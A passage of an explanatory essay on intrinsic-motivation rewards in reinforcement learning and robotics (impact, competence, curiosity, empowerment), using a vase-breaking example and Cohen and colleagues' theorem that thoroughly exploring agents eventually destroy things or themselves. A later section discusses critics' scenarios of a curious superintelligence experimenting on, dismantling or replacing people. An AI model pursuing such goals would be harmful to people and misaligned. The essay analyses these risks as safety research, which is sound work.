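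Breaking the vase earns the robot 8, but only once. This permanent change also makes the things around it count as new. As long as the shards are in view, an open door with a broken vase is a different state from an open door with a whole one, so the visit counts start again and the next opening earns 3.

A vase that survives being tipped over earns the robot far more reward, because the robot can tip it over again. A reward for impact can therefore favour reversible changes, but this protects the vase only for a while. If the robot spends nine actions tipping the vase over and standing it back up, then smashes it with the tenth for another 8, its total reward is about 51.7, more than any total in the table.

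The formula doesn't account for whether anyone wants the change. The distance between whole and broken is the same in both directions, so mending a vase would earn as much reward as breaking it, and mopping up a spill as much as causing one. Reversibility affects the reward only through the visit counts, and can either raise or lower it.

Breaking things often doesn't increase an agent's total reward when it also has a task. Agents usually receive the task reward plus the impact reward multiplied by some weight w. In the earlier box-delivery example, a detour to a vase on a side table reduced the robot's discounted task reward by about 0.06. If the robot breaks the vase on its sixth step, it gains w × 8 × 0.95⁶, or about 5.9w, so the detour increases its total reward only if w is above roughly 0.01. Raileanu and Rocktäschel used weights of 0.1 and 0.5, but their distances were on a different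 scale, so we can't tell from those weights whether their agents would have made the detour. Breaking the vase also doesn't increase the total reward if φ leaves out the vase.

RIDE's reward falls with repeated visits to a state, but this only partly matches the way White's effectance fades, because RIDE resets its visit counts every episode. If an episode is a working day, the robot gets as much reward for breaking a vase tomorrow as for breaking one today.

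Raileanu and Rocktäschel recognised that their agent might be drawn to undesirable changes, and tested this in a maze with moving obstacles. Chasing the obstacles would have earned a large impact reward, but the agent learned to avoid them. This is reassuring about harms the designer has thought of, because the agent lost a full point for a collision and the episode ended, so it could earn nothing more. No such penalty would deter the agent from breaking a vase that the designer forgot about. Raileanu and Rocktäschel list telling desirable from undesirable impact as future work.

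### Impact rewards after RIDE

Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, dropped the distance and counted changes instead. In their method, C-BET, the reward is

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

where c is the difference between the agent's surroundings before and after the action, and N counts how often that change, or the new state, has occurred. They had a good reason to avoid distances. In one of their gridworlds the code for the agent was 10 and the code for a key was 5, so an agent with a distance reward got more for walking about than for picking up the key. The "size" of a change can be an accident of how someone numbered the objects.

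C-BET rewards rare changes, and breakage tends to be rare because a vase can break only once. Suppose a robot gets a new vase every episode, and in each of fifty episodes it opens a door twenty times and breaks the vase. It has then seen 1,000 door openings and 50 breakages. If each resulting state has the same count as the change that produced it, the next opening earns 1/2,000 and the next breakage 1/100, which is twenty times as much. These numbers are invented too, and they leave out that C-BET resets its counts at random moments to keep the reward from dying away, so old changes earn larger rewards again from time to time.

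Parisi and colleagues trained agents without a task in three MiniGrid environments, then moved them to ten environments, seven of which were new. One measure of performance was how many different interactions the agents had with objects. C-BET had the most, while RIDE did little better than random actions. More interactions are better for exploration, but assessing side effects would require knowing which interactions were necessary for the task. Parisi and colleagues warn that harmful objects might make an agent curious, and that self-driving cars "cannot run over pedestrians just for the sake of curiosity".

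Some "impact" rewards don't require any effect on the world. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) presents one for robots that explore indoor spaces, based on the difference between two consecutive observations. This rewards a robot for changing its own view, so it could earn a lot of reward by turning corners and seeing new rooms, without touching anything.

In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) dealt with this problem by training a network to mask out a real robot arm in camera images, so that only changes to other things counted. The arm explored two play kitchens, each about a metre across, and practised near six objects: a cabinet, a knife, a hanging pan, a shelf, a fridge and a pot. It made roughly 100 to 150 attempts per object. The researchers rewarded the arm for the amount of visible change and for trying things whose effects it couldn't yet predict.

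The researchers then showed the robot pictures of goals and gave it ten tries at each. It opened the cabinet ten times, the shelf eight times and the fridge seven times, and picked up the knife six times. A version with only the change reward opened the cabinet seven times, the shelf nine times and the fridge five times, but never picked up the knife. An earlier method, in which much of the learning was about the arm itself, opened the cabinet twice and failed at the other three tasks. So a reward for visible change does get a physical robot to handle objects and learn useful skills from doing so.

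During exploration, Mendonca and colleagues counted a pot as a success whether the robot had pushed it, lifted it or knocked it over. When the knife or pan fell, a person put it back. The robot measured change from the first image of each attempt, because the difference between consecutive frames was too small to detect reliably. If it opened a door and then closed it, it lost the reward for the open door. RIDE's robot can earn reward by undoing its changes, but this one does best by making a change early and leaving it. Its reward is almost exactly the opposite of a penalty for departing from the starting state.

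More recent work has had mixed results. Ferrao and Cunha (2025), in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, combined C-BET with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. The agent did slightly better in Crafter, a survival game, and worse in MiniGrid. The MiniGrid result is surprising because the task was to find a key and unlock a door, which C-BET should encourage, and C-BET had helped there with an older algorithm. An impact reward can apparently distract an agent from its task even when the task is to change something. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most intrinsic rewards have nothing to keep them consistent with long-term task reward.

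Much of the newest robotics work rewards touch. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that seeks contact and learns to grasp without any task reward. *ContactExplorer* (2026) rewards new combinations of fingers and parts of an object. A robot can earn such a reward by handling a vase gently, so it needn't change its environment much. But the reward doesn't require gentleness unless someone adds that requirement, and *PlayPolicy* (2026) criticizes intrinsic rewards for not steering robots towards safe contact.

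### A robot that sets its own goals

A competence drive rewards progress towards a goal, not change itself. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) tested such a drive on a physical robot in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*.

A 3D-printed humanoid torso sat in front of two joysticks. The robot could move its left arm, which had four joints. The right joystick steered a second, smaller robot, which could hit a tennis ball around an arena. A fast ball lit up a ring of lights, and a ball that touched the edge set off a sound. The left joystick did nothing. The robot started without this information and received only the positions or values of 15 things, including its own hand and eight distractors that it could not affect.

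In each attempt, the robot picked one of the 15 things and a path for it to follow over the next five seconds. It then repeated whichever earlier movement had come closest to that result, with some random variation. Its intrinsic reward was its progress:

progress = (distance from the goal on the most similar earlier attempt) − (distance from the goal now)

The robot mostly chose to practise with things on which it had recently made progress. Forestier and colleagues compared this with random goals, goals for the ball only, a hand-designed order of practice, and random movements. Each trial had 5,000 attempts and took about ten hours. They ran one trial of random movements and three of each other method.

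The robots that followed their progress explored far more than most of the others and discovered how to set off the lights and sounds. The robots with random goals did about as well. With three trials each, a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but most of the benefit seems to have come from having many goals rather than from the reward for mastery. The robots that aimed only for the ball did no better than random movement, because they hadn't learned to use the joystick.

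Progress did affect the order of practice. The robots started with easy things, and rarely practised with an object until they had managed to move it. They first moved most objects by accident. In the trials with random goals, robots practising hand movements also hit the left joystick in about one attempt in ten, and robots practising with the left joystick moved the right one in about one attempt in twenty. The method depends on these accidents because each one gives the robot something new to learn, but in a room full of vases, many such accidents would be side effects.

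The apparatus also undid the robot's changes. The arm returned to its resting position after every attempt, the smaller robot's rotation was reset to zero every 40 attempts, and the arena sloped so that the ball rolled back towards the middle. As with the infants' mobile, we therefore can't tell how much lasting change the robot would have caused without these resets.

### When practice protects the vase

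Practice usually requires an object that still works. Suppose a robot wants to slide a vase 10 centimetres along a table, and misses by 6 centimetres on its first try and 3 on its second. If it earns one point of reward for each centimetre of improvement, it has earned 3 points and can still earn up to 3 more. If the vase falls off the table, the robot can no longer earn them. An impact reward would give it a bonus for the fall.

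Rewards for mastery also favour effects the robot can produce reliably, because it must reach the same goal again to show improvement. A door that opens and closes or a joystick that springs back is therefore good to practise on. This preference is the main reason to expect competence drives to cause less lasting damage than impact rewards.

However, this protection works fully only if the robot plans ahead. Forestier and colleagues' robot chose what to practise from its recent progress and didn't consider the later consequences of its movements. Given a vase, it would have had to break one to learn that broken vases are bad for practice, and would then have moved on to something else. The protection also fades as the robot improves. Once it can place the vase perfectly, it has no more progress to make, and the reward gives it no reason to keep the vase whole. Objects it isn't practising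 with have no protection.

Some mastery rewards can make damage a goal. Lintunen and colleagues describe an early system, by Barto, Singh and co-workers, in which the designers marked certain events, such as a light turning on, as important. The first time such an event happened, the agent added a new skill for making it happen again. If the designers had marked a vase smashing as important, one accident would give the agent a reason to practise smashing vases. Another system they describe, RIG, learns to generate goals that resemble what it has already seen, so once it has seen shards, it may set itself the goal of producing them. To practise breaking things, an agent needs more things to break, and a simulator that replaces the vase after every episode provides them.

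A different kind of competence reward goes to agents whose skills are easy to tell apart. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for one of these, DIAYN:

r = log q(z | s′) − log p(z)

Here z is the skill the agent is using, p(z) is the chance of picking that skill, and q(z | s′) is the probability a second network assigns to it given the new state. With two equally likely skills, the agent earns log 2, or about 0.69, for reaching a state that identifies the skill with certainty, and nothing for a state that is equally likely under both. Suppose one skill breaks the vase and the other leaves it alone. Once the vase breaks, every state in which it is visible identifies the skill, so the agent earns the full reward at every step until the episode ends. It could earn as much with harmless skills, such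 as standing in different corners. But a permanent change is a convenient way to keep the skill identifiable, while a reversible one stops helping once the agent undoes it.

DIAYN agents may often be too limited to exploit this. Kayal and colleagues found that learning different skills didn't help agents explore MiniGrid. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards, using agents that had to learn a crafting game from images. Many of the competency rewards, a group that includes DIAYN's relatives and empowerment, were no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that the agents' estimates of how actions relate to outcomes break down when the agents observe so much at once. If so, better estimates would help these agents learn both useful and destructive skills.

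The range of goals also limits what a competence drive can do. Forestier and colleagues gave their robot its 15 kinds of goal, all of them about positions, brightness or pitch, so it could never have set out to shatter anything. CURIOUS, a later system that Lintunen and colleagues describe, also chose among groups of goals that people had defined by hand as it learned to move cubes with a robotic arm. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that open-ended learning is valuable because robots acquire skills nobody anticipated, which helps when people can't specify tasks fully. Limiting a robot to a short list of safe goals gives up much of that value, but a robot that invents goals from what its camera sees can invent ones its designers would have excluded.

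## Curiosity: rewards for learning

A curiosity reward depends on what an agent learns or fails to predict. A robot may have to move things to earn the reward, but it earns nothing for moving them if it could already predict the result. How much the robot disturbs its surroundings depends on where it can keep learning or keep finding outcomes it can't predict, and that depends on how the designer measures curiosity.

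### Three ways to measure curiosity

The simplest measure is *prediction error*. Before each action the robot predicts what it will sense next, and it earns more the further off the prediction was. One common version is

r = −log₂ q(o)

where o is what the robot then observes and q(o) is the probability it had given to observing that. A result that the robot had thought as likely as heads on a coin toss earns 1 bit. A result that it had given one chance in 1,024 earns 10 bits.

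*Learning progress* is the fall in those errors over time:

progress = (average error a while ago) − (average error now)

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) measures a robot's progress by comparing its average prediction error, typically taken over about 25 errors, with the same average 15 attempts earlier. Progress is negative when the robot's predictions get worse.

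*Information gain* needs a list of the ways the world might be, with a probability for each. The reward is the size of the shift in those probabilities after an observation:

gain = Σ b′(Q) log₂ ( b′(Q) / b(Q) )

Here b(Q) is the probability of a possible world Q before the observation, b′(Q) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible worlds.

Suppose a robot stands between a lamp and a television. The lamp's switch either always works or isn't connected to anything, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of one half. The television shows a black or white screen at random, and the robot knows this. In the table, learning progress is the fall in squared error from one attempt to the next, without averaging.

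| Reward | Ten presses of the switch | Ten looks at the television |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Learning progress | 0.25 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 |

The robot learns how the switch works from the first press, so the other nine presses earn little reward on any measure. The television stays as hard to predict on the tenth look as on the first, but the robot has nothing to learn from it, so the television is the better choice only if the reward is prediction error.

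Learning progress and information gain give the same result for the lamp, but they can differ in other cases. Information gain requires the designer to supply the possible worlds, which is easy for one switch but infeasible for a whole kitchen. Learning progress requires only a record of the robot's own errors, so it is much easier to use on a physical robot. But it depends on what the robot can learn. A robot whose predictor is too simple for music would make no progress at a piano, even if there was a lot left to learn about pianos.

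A reward for learning progress can also go wrong when a robot compares errors from different activities. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that switches between activities. If its average error is 0.8 at gripping an object and 0.1 at turning its head, switching from gripping to head-turning looks like progress of 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. It would earn the most reward by switching back and forth between hard and easy activities. To prevent this, their system sorts experiences into kinds and measures progress separately for each.

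### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when something in its environment stays unpredictable, which researchers call the noisy television problem. An agent rewarded for surprise explores a maze because each corridor is surprising at first and then becomes familiar. If one wall has a television showing static, the agent stops there and stays, because the static never becomes familiar. A screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step gives 10 bits of surprise every time, no matter how long the agent watches.

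The vase is fairly safe from this agent. Suppose seeing the vase shatter gives the agent 30 bits of surprise, once. On a five-step round trip to the vase, the agent would miss 50 bits of static, so it leaves the vase alone. If the vase is within reach and takes one step to break, the agent gives up 10 bits for 30, breaks it, and goes back to the static. It would do the same with anything else breakable within reach, but it wouldn't search the building for more.

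Without a television, the agent has to find noise elsewhere. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a robot built to seek out unpredictable situations might keep running fast into a wall, which they note can be dangerous as well as useless. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it takes exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, which the robot lacks. People are another source of noise that doesn't run out. If a robot gets surprise from startling people, it has a reason to keep startling them, and it could do so without damaging any objects.

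Changing the reward formula may only change what the agent gets stuck on. Belikov argues that every information-based reward has some version of this problem and that it probably can't be solved inside the agent. He compares it to computer games, which hook people who still have to stop to eat, and suggests giving simulated agents a limited supply of energy so that they have to stop too. That might keep a robot from staring at one thing, but it would also send it back out several times a day among vases it could break.

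### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues' main test of learning progress was the Playground experiment. They put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with some toys. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg with a chosen strength and angle, or crouch and bite. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it could see a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot wasn't programmed with the information that biting works only on a toy, or that it had to be looking at a toy to detect it swinging. Random movements almost never produced a bite or a swing.

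In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot at first did everything equally often, usually without a toy in view. Then it stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head. Next it spent a period biting in all directions, whether or not a toy was there, and then a period bashing in the same way. After that it went back to looking, this time around one of the toys, which kept passing in and out of its view. It then concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on looking at and bashing the toy it could set swinging.

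This order goes from simple to complicated, though nobody had told the robot which activity was easiest. Looking has two settings, biting has three and bashing has four. The robot moved on from each activity because its predictions had stopped improving.

A run took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the mat on them, and ran 200 more experiments in simulation. The simulated robot learned to reliably bite the right toy in every run and bash the right toy in 78% of them. In 34% of runs, the behaviors appeared in the full order, with looking first and clumsy attempts before successful ones for both biting and bashing. The researchers consider that high, given how many orders were possible. In a separate simulation, a robot with the same reward consistently avoided a part of its world where it could learn nothing.

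The robot bashed toys because it could learn to predict how they would swing. It got no reward for the swinging itself. It is harder to say whether the robot would have done any harm, because its effects, like those of the infants on their mobiles, could not last. The researchers made sure that every toy had come to rest before the next action, so that the robot could learn in a reasonable time without having to plan ahead.

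The formula gives some idea of how the robot would have treated a vase. Suppose the robot has been predicting the vase perfectly, with errors of 0, and then breaks it and makes an error of 1. Its average over the last 25 errors rises to 0.04, so its progress is −0.04 on each of 15 attempts. Later, when the error has dropped out of the recent average but still counts in the older one, the robot gets 0.04 on each of 15 attempts. The rewards from this single accident add up to zero, or slightly less if the robot discounts later rewards.

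A cupboard full of identical glasses would be different, because the robot could get better at predicting where the pieces go each time it broke one. It would then have a reason to keep breaking glasses until its predictions stopped improving. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot looked only one step ahead, so it would not have considered what it could no longer do with the broken glasses. The shards might also give it something new to learn about. Rewarding learning progress therefore protects unique objects better than plentiful ones, which is roughly the reverse of what C-BET does by rewarding rare changes.

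### The alarm that may never ring

The agents in the television and play mat examples were still learning, so they may just have failed to find a better policy. Viteri and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the best possible policies exactly for the machine from the first section, whose alarm rings once or never. The agent had to choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its lively display, and it could hear the alarm either way.

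The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the alarm never ringing. If it does ring, each possible time is half as likely as the one before. Learning whether and when the alarm rings therefore gives the agent 2 bits of information on average.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, total prediction error is about 2.7 bits for inspecting and 8.0 for playing. The first reading gives 2 bits of surprise in either case, because the inspection result comes with a random colour, and a playing agent sees a random digit and colour. After that, the display gives a playing agent one more bit every second step, because each colour is a fresh coin toss. The alarm also surprises a playing agent more, because it hasn't found out whether to expect one.

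Information gain gives about 1.7 bits for inspecting and 1.3 for playing, so it favours inspecting. The coin tosses add nothing, because the agent knows from the start that they are coin tosses. Inspecting scores higher because it provides one of the 2 bits immediately, while a playing agent has to wait for both.

Rewarding an agent for unfamiliar observations works no better than rewarding it for surprise. Viteri and colleagues examine a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has seen an observation. After inspecting, an agent sees almost nothing but the same blank reading, while the display keeps producing varied labels. Over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection.

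Without discounting, even information gain fails to favor inspecting over playing. Both earn 2 bits, because an agent that listens for long enough becomes almost certain of the answer on average. But an agent that skips the inspection can never settle the question completely, because silence so far doesn't rule out a later alarm.

Some rewards that look like information gain can also favor learning less, because they add up every change in the agent's beliefs along the way. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts all at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits in the first case and 3 in the second. If the reward is instead the total amount by which the agent's probabilities move, learning all four facts at once scores 1.875, as sixteen equally likely possibilities become one certainty. Learning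 three facts one at a time scores 1 for each, or 3 in all.

These results come from toy worlds that Viteri and colleagues built to make the rewards fail, so they don't show how often such failures occur. But insufficient training isn't always the cause, because these policies are the best ones for the rewards in question.

These examples also weaken the second premise of the argument in the first section, that the behaviour earning most of the reward changes things nobody asked the agent to change. An agent at the lively display only presses buttons. In a separate three-state example, Viteri and colleagues rewarded an agent for spreading its time evenly over different states. Every optimal policy went to a random state and stayed there, so the visits were spread out only when averaged over many runs. A curious agent can explore poorly and, for the same reason, be fairly harmless. But this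 depends on what its actions affect, because the agent would have pressed the buttons just as often if they had controlled the heating instead of a display.

### What thorough exploration would involve

To prevent agents from getting stuck staring at screens, a designer might insist on a guarantee that the agent will explore enough. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a very strong guarantee of this kind has an alarming consequence.

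Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. A computable environment is one whose responses, including random ones, a computer program could generate. In any such environment, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable from its position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The environment never resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of the agent's future is scaled so that 1 means full reward at every step from now on.

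Optimality is judged from the agent's position, so an agent that has fallen down a well, where the best possible reward is zero, still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

Theorem 1 also needs an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", which is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may get full reward repeatedly, but it can't settle into getting nearly full reward forever. Given this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

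An event stays accessible if the agent returns infinitely often to some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. For a vase, the situation might be "the vase is within reach" and the plan might be "push it". An event becomes inaccessible if such opportunities eventually run out.

#### Why the agent tries everything

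The proof first shows that the agent tries every plan infinitely often. Suppose instead that the agent keeps ending up near the vase but only ever pushes it three times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one except that a fourth push would bring full reward forever. Since the agent never makes that push, its observations fit both environments equally well, and it behaves the same in both.

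In the imaginary environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by pushing once more. Under the No Heaven assumption, its value doesn't approach 1, the best achievable there. But the agent is supposed to be optimal in every computable environment, including this one, so it can't stop at three pushes. The same reasoning rules out stopping at any other number, and Cohen and colleagues extend it from single actions to plans of any length.

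The rest of the proof takes a line. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of causing the event, the probability that it still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1%, that is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. With infinitely many attempts, it is zero.

#### Destroying the agent, or the vase

Cohen and colleagues named the theorem after the event "the agent gets destroyed". Either the agent eventually destroys itself, or it reaches a point where it no longer has any way to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its power to act. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. They compare this with mental hospitals, where the staff know that people can harm themselves even with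 a pen.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to test whether jumping from high enough would let it fly, even if it considers this unlikely. One of the three authors wondered the same thing about himself as a child. He thought it unlikely and didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem covers any event, including breaking a vase. The agent either breaks the vase or eventually reaches a point after which it has no real chance to. The vase might survive because someone locked it away, or because the agent had already destroyed itself.

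Rewarding the agent for keeping the vase whole isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 at every step while the vase is whole, and nothing once it has broken. The value of leaving it alone is 0.9, which is less than 1, so the No Heaven assumption holds. The agent must therefore keep checking whether pushing the vase might lead to something better, and eventually the vase breaks. After that, the best possible value is zero and the agent achieves it, so the guarantee holds. If the reward for an intact vase were 1, the assumption would fail and this proof would no longer apply. But Cohen and colleagues point out that every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far tries everything, whether or not the assumption holds.

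The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so the vase could survive for a very long time. It also doesn't imply that the agent breaks things often, since the attempts can become rarer and rarer.

#### Which agents the theorem covers

The word "curiosity" in the paper's title is broader than the result. The theorem requires that an agent eventually act optimally in every computable world. A curiosity bonus doesn't by itself meet that requirement, and an agent can meet a version of it without one. For example, an agent using Thompson sampling picks a possible world at random, according to how probable it currently thinks each one is, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then picks again. It gets no bonus for learning, yet it is optimal in a slightly weaker, averaged sense, for which Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem.

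An agent that keeps watching static doesn't come close to trying everything, so the theorem's proof doesn't apply to it. Nor does it apply to the robot dog, which abandoned activities once they stopped teaching it anything. Agents that seek information gain come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, satisfy one of the guarantees, but the guarantee comes from their exact schedule for when to explore. Adding a small information bonus to a task reward doesn't provide such a schedule.

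Cohen and colleagues also give an example of a sensible agent to which the theorem does not apply. Suppose a safe lever always gives half a point. A risky lever either gives nothing until some unknown time and a full point ever after, or never gives anything, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to "never". With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the risky lever at the start, because doing so raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the risky lever will ever give a point is only about 1 in 103. The value of another try is then at most about 0.455, below the safe lever's 0.5, so the agent should stick with the safe lever permanently. That choice might be wrong forever, so an agent that accepts this risk has no guarantee of optimality in every world. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up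 on exploration is reasonable here. Their proposed agent, Mentee, leaves the exploring to a mentor.

How much this matters for real machines is debatable. Cohen and colleagues say they chose general environments because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, and that the problem won't simply go away as AI improves. But no trained robot has a guarantee that covers every computable world, and few designers who knew the theorem would want one.

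The theorem's more practical lesson concerns a common assumption in reinforcement learning research, that an agent can always get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake. Under this assumption, a broken vase can always be made whole again. Most curiosity experiments make the assumption true by resetting the environment. An exploration method that looks good under these conditions may be reckless in a house, where some damage is permanent.

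### Would a curious AI keep people around?

In July 2023, in a live discussion about his new company xAI, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make very advanced AI safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes him at length. Musk wanted an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He expected an AI trying to understand the universe to favour people because he thought "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into the exact opposite.

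Musk still held this view in October 2026, when he talked to his biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the interview on the business site Huxiu, reports that he named truth-seeking and curiosity about the universe as the most important principles for safe AI. He said a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. He also said people could not expect to stay in control of a superintelligence, which would treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He thought the danger to human survival remained real.

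Alexander replied to the 2023 version that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. An AI that found people interesting might be as interested in their suffering as in their happiness, and might keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It could also lose interest. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Studying a civilisation by leaving it running may also use a lot of resources, so the AI might take a few thousand people apart to learn the principles, then run simulations of the rest that use fewer resources.

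Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to build such an AI. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that sent probes to Neptune and dug up Mayan cities might be trying to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, the easiest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system. If it judged how interesting things are by their complexity, as information theory defines it, it might want to replace people with random noise, which is more complex by that definition. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity are best satisfied by something people would find dull.

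The noisy television and the lively display are real examples of what Alexander was guessing at. An AI that maximised prediction error would have no special use for people, since static is harder to predict. Rewarding learning progress wouldn't make people safe either, because the AI would move on from any subject it had mastered or couldn't master. Musk's argument is strongest if the reward is information gain. An AI that values information has a reason not to destroy something unique before learning from it, just as a robot practising with a vase has a reason not to drop it. But that reason applies only while there is something left to learn, and a complete enough record of people would serve the AI as well as the people themselves.

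The nature reserve is also a doubtful comparison. An observer who never interferes often can't tell what causes what, which is why the infants in the mobile experiments kicked, paused and kicked again. A *maximally* curious AI would want to run experiments on the chimpanzees. People mostly leave chimpanzees in reserves alone because they have values besides curiosity, including values about how to treat animals. Musk's proposal was meant to avoid programming such values into the AI.

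Another difficulty is that people need resources. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. What matters, then, is whether people are the *most* interesting use of the matter and energy they need, not just whether they are interesting. Musk's comparison with Mars doesn't address this, because a superintelligence could turn the Earth into something else, such as a giant particle accelerator (Alexander's example).

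None of these replies shows that curiosity is a bad trait in an AI. Alexander admired the goal of understanding the universe and shared Musk's unease about giving an AI one particular culture's morality, but he objected to making curiosity an AI's only goal. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI with no goal except curiosity would have no reason to obey.

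## Empowerment: a reward for being able to cause change

A robot that has learned all it can about a building gets no more reward from curiosity, but it can still prefer one situation to another. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this kind of preference with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even with no wine in the house, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment is a numerical measure of this preparedness. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as measuring the options that are both available and visible to an organism.

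### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment comes from information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The *mutual information* between a robot's actions and what it later senses is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the robot will sense, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the robot did. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to switch on a lamp. If the switch works, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp before we know the robot's choice and none afterwards, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch isn't connected to anything, knowing the choice doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is zero.

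A robot that always switches the lamp on also gets zero, because nobody was in doubt about the lamp to begin with. Xu and Triesch's influence score has the same feature, which is why it falls to zero for an infant who never stops kicking. Empowerment avoids this by using the *channel capacity*, the highest mutual information that any way of choosing could produce. A telephone line's capacity is how much it could carry, even when nobody is on the phone. For n steps ahead, the formula is

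Eₙ(r) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S | r)

where r is the current state of the world, A₁ to Aₙ are the robot's next n actions, and S is what it senses after the last one. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the possible sequences of actions.

Unreliable actions count for less. If the switch works only half the time, the lamp's capacity is about 0.32 bits, however the robot chooses. If every action has one certain result, there is no leftover uncertainty, and the formula reduces to

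Eₙ = log₂(number of different outcomes the robot could sense)

A robot on a grid whose four moves lead to four different cells has 2 bits of one-step empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* adds that the robot's own estimate of its empowerment depends on whether it knows where it is. On an infinite grid, a robot with no idea of its starting position can't predict where any move will take it, so it estimates its empowerment as zero.

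Salge and colleagues describe a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put, so it has 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits where those sequences lead to only 11 cells to 5.52 bits where they lead to 46. An agent that maximises empowerment in such a maze heads for places from which it can quickly reach many others. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that the best states are central among the futures an agent can reach, though they needn't be in the physical middle.

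### Having options and using them

Empowerment depends only on what an agent could do, so a robot in front of a lamp gets the same reward whether it plays with the switch or leaves it alone. Salge and colleagues stress that the agent uses the probabilities that achieve the maximum only to work out how good its position is, and does not act on them.

Learning algorithms often blur this difference. Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, so a designer may instead reward the mutual information that the agent's current policy produces. Belikov calls this on-policy empowerment. It can't exceed the maximum, and an agent can raise it by varying what it does.

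The difference can determine whether a robot breaks a vase. Suppose the robot can ring one of two bells or smash the vase at each step, can tell the three results apart, and discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9. If the reward is true empowerment, the robot gets log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at every step while the vase is whole, and 1 bit at every step after it breaks, so it gets the most reward by ringing bells forever.

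With the on-policy version of the reward, the robot earns at most 1 bit per step by ringing only the bells, so it has to smash the vase some of the time to earn more. The best policy smashes it with a probability of about 13% at each step, which would destroy about half of such vases within five steps. Different numbers would change the rate, but the best policy would always include some chance of smashing, because the first bit of added variety increases the reward by more than the expected loss. A designer who thinks of empowerment as a reward for keeping options open may therefore get an agent that uses those options, including the destructive ones.

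### A blackout and a notebook

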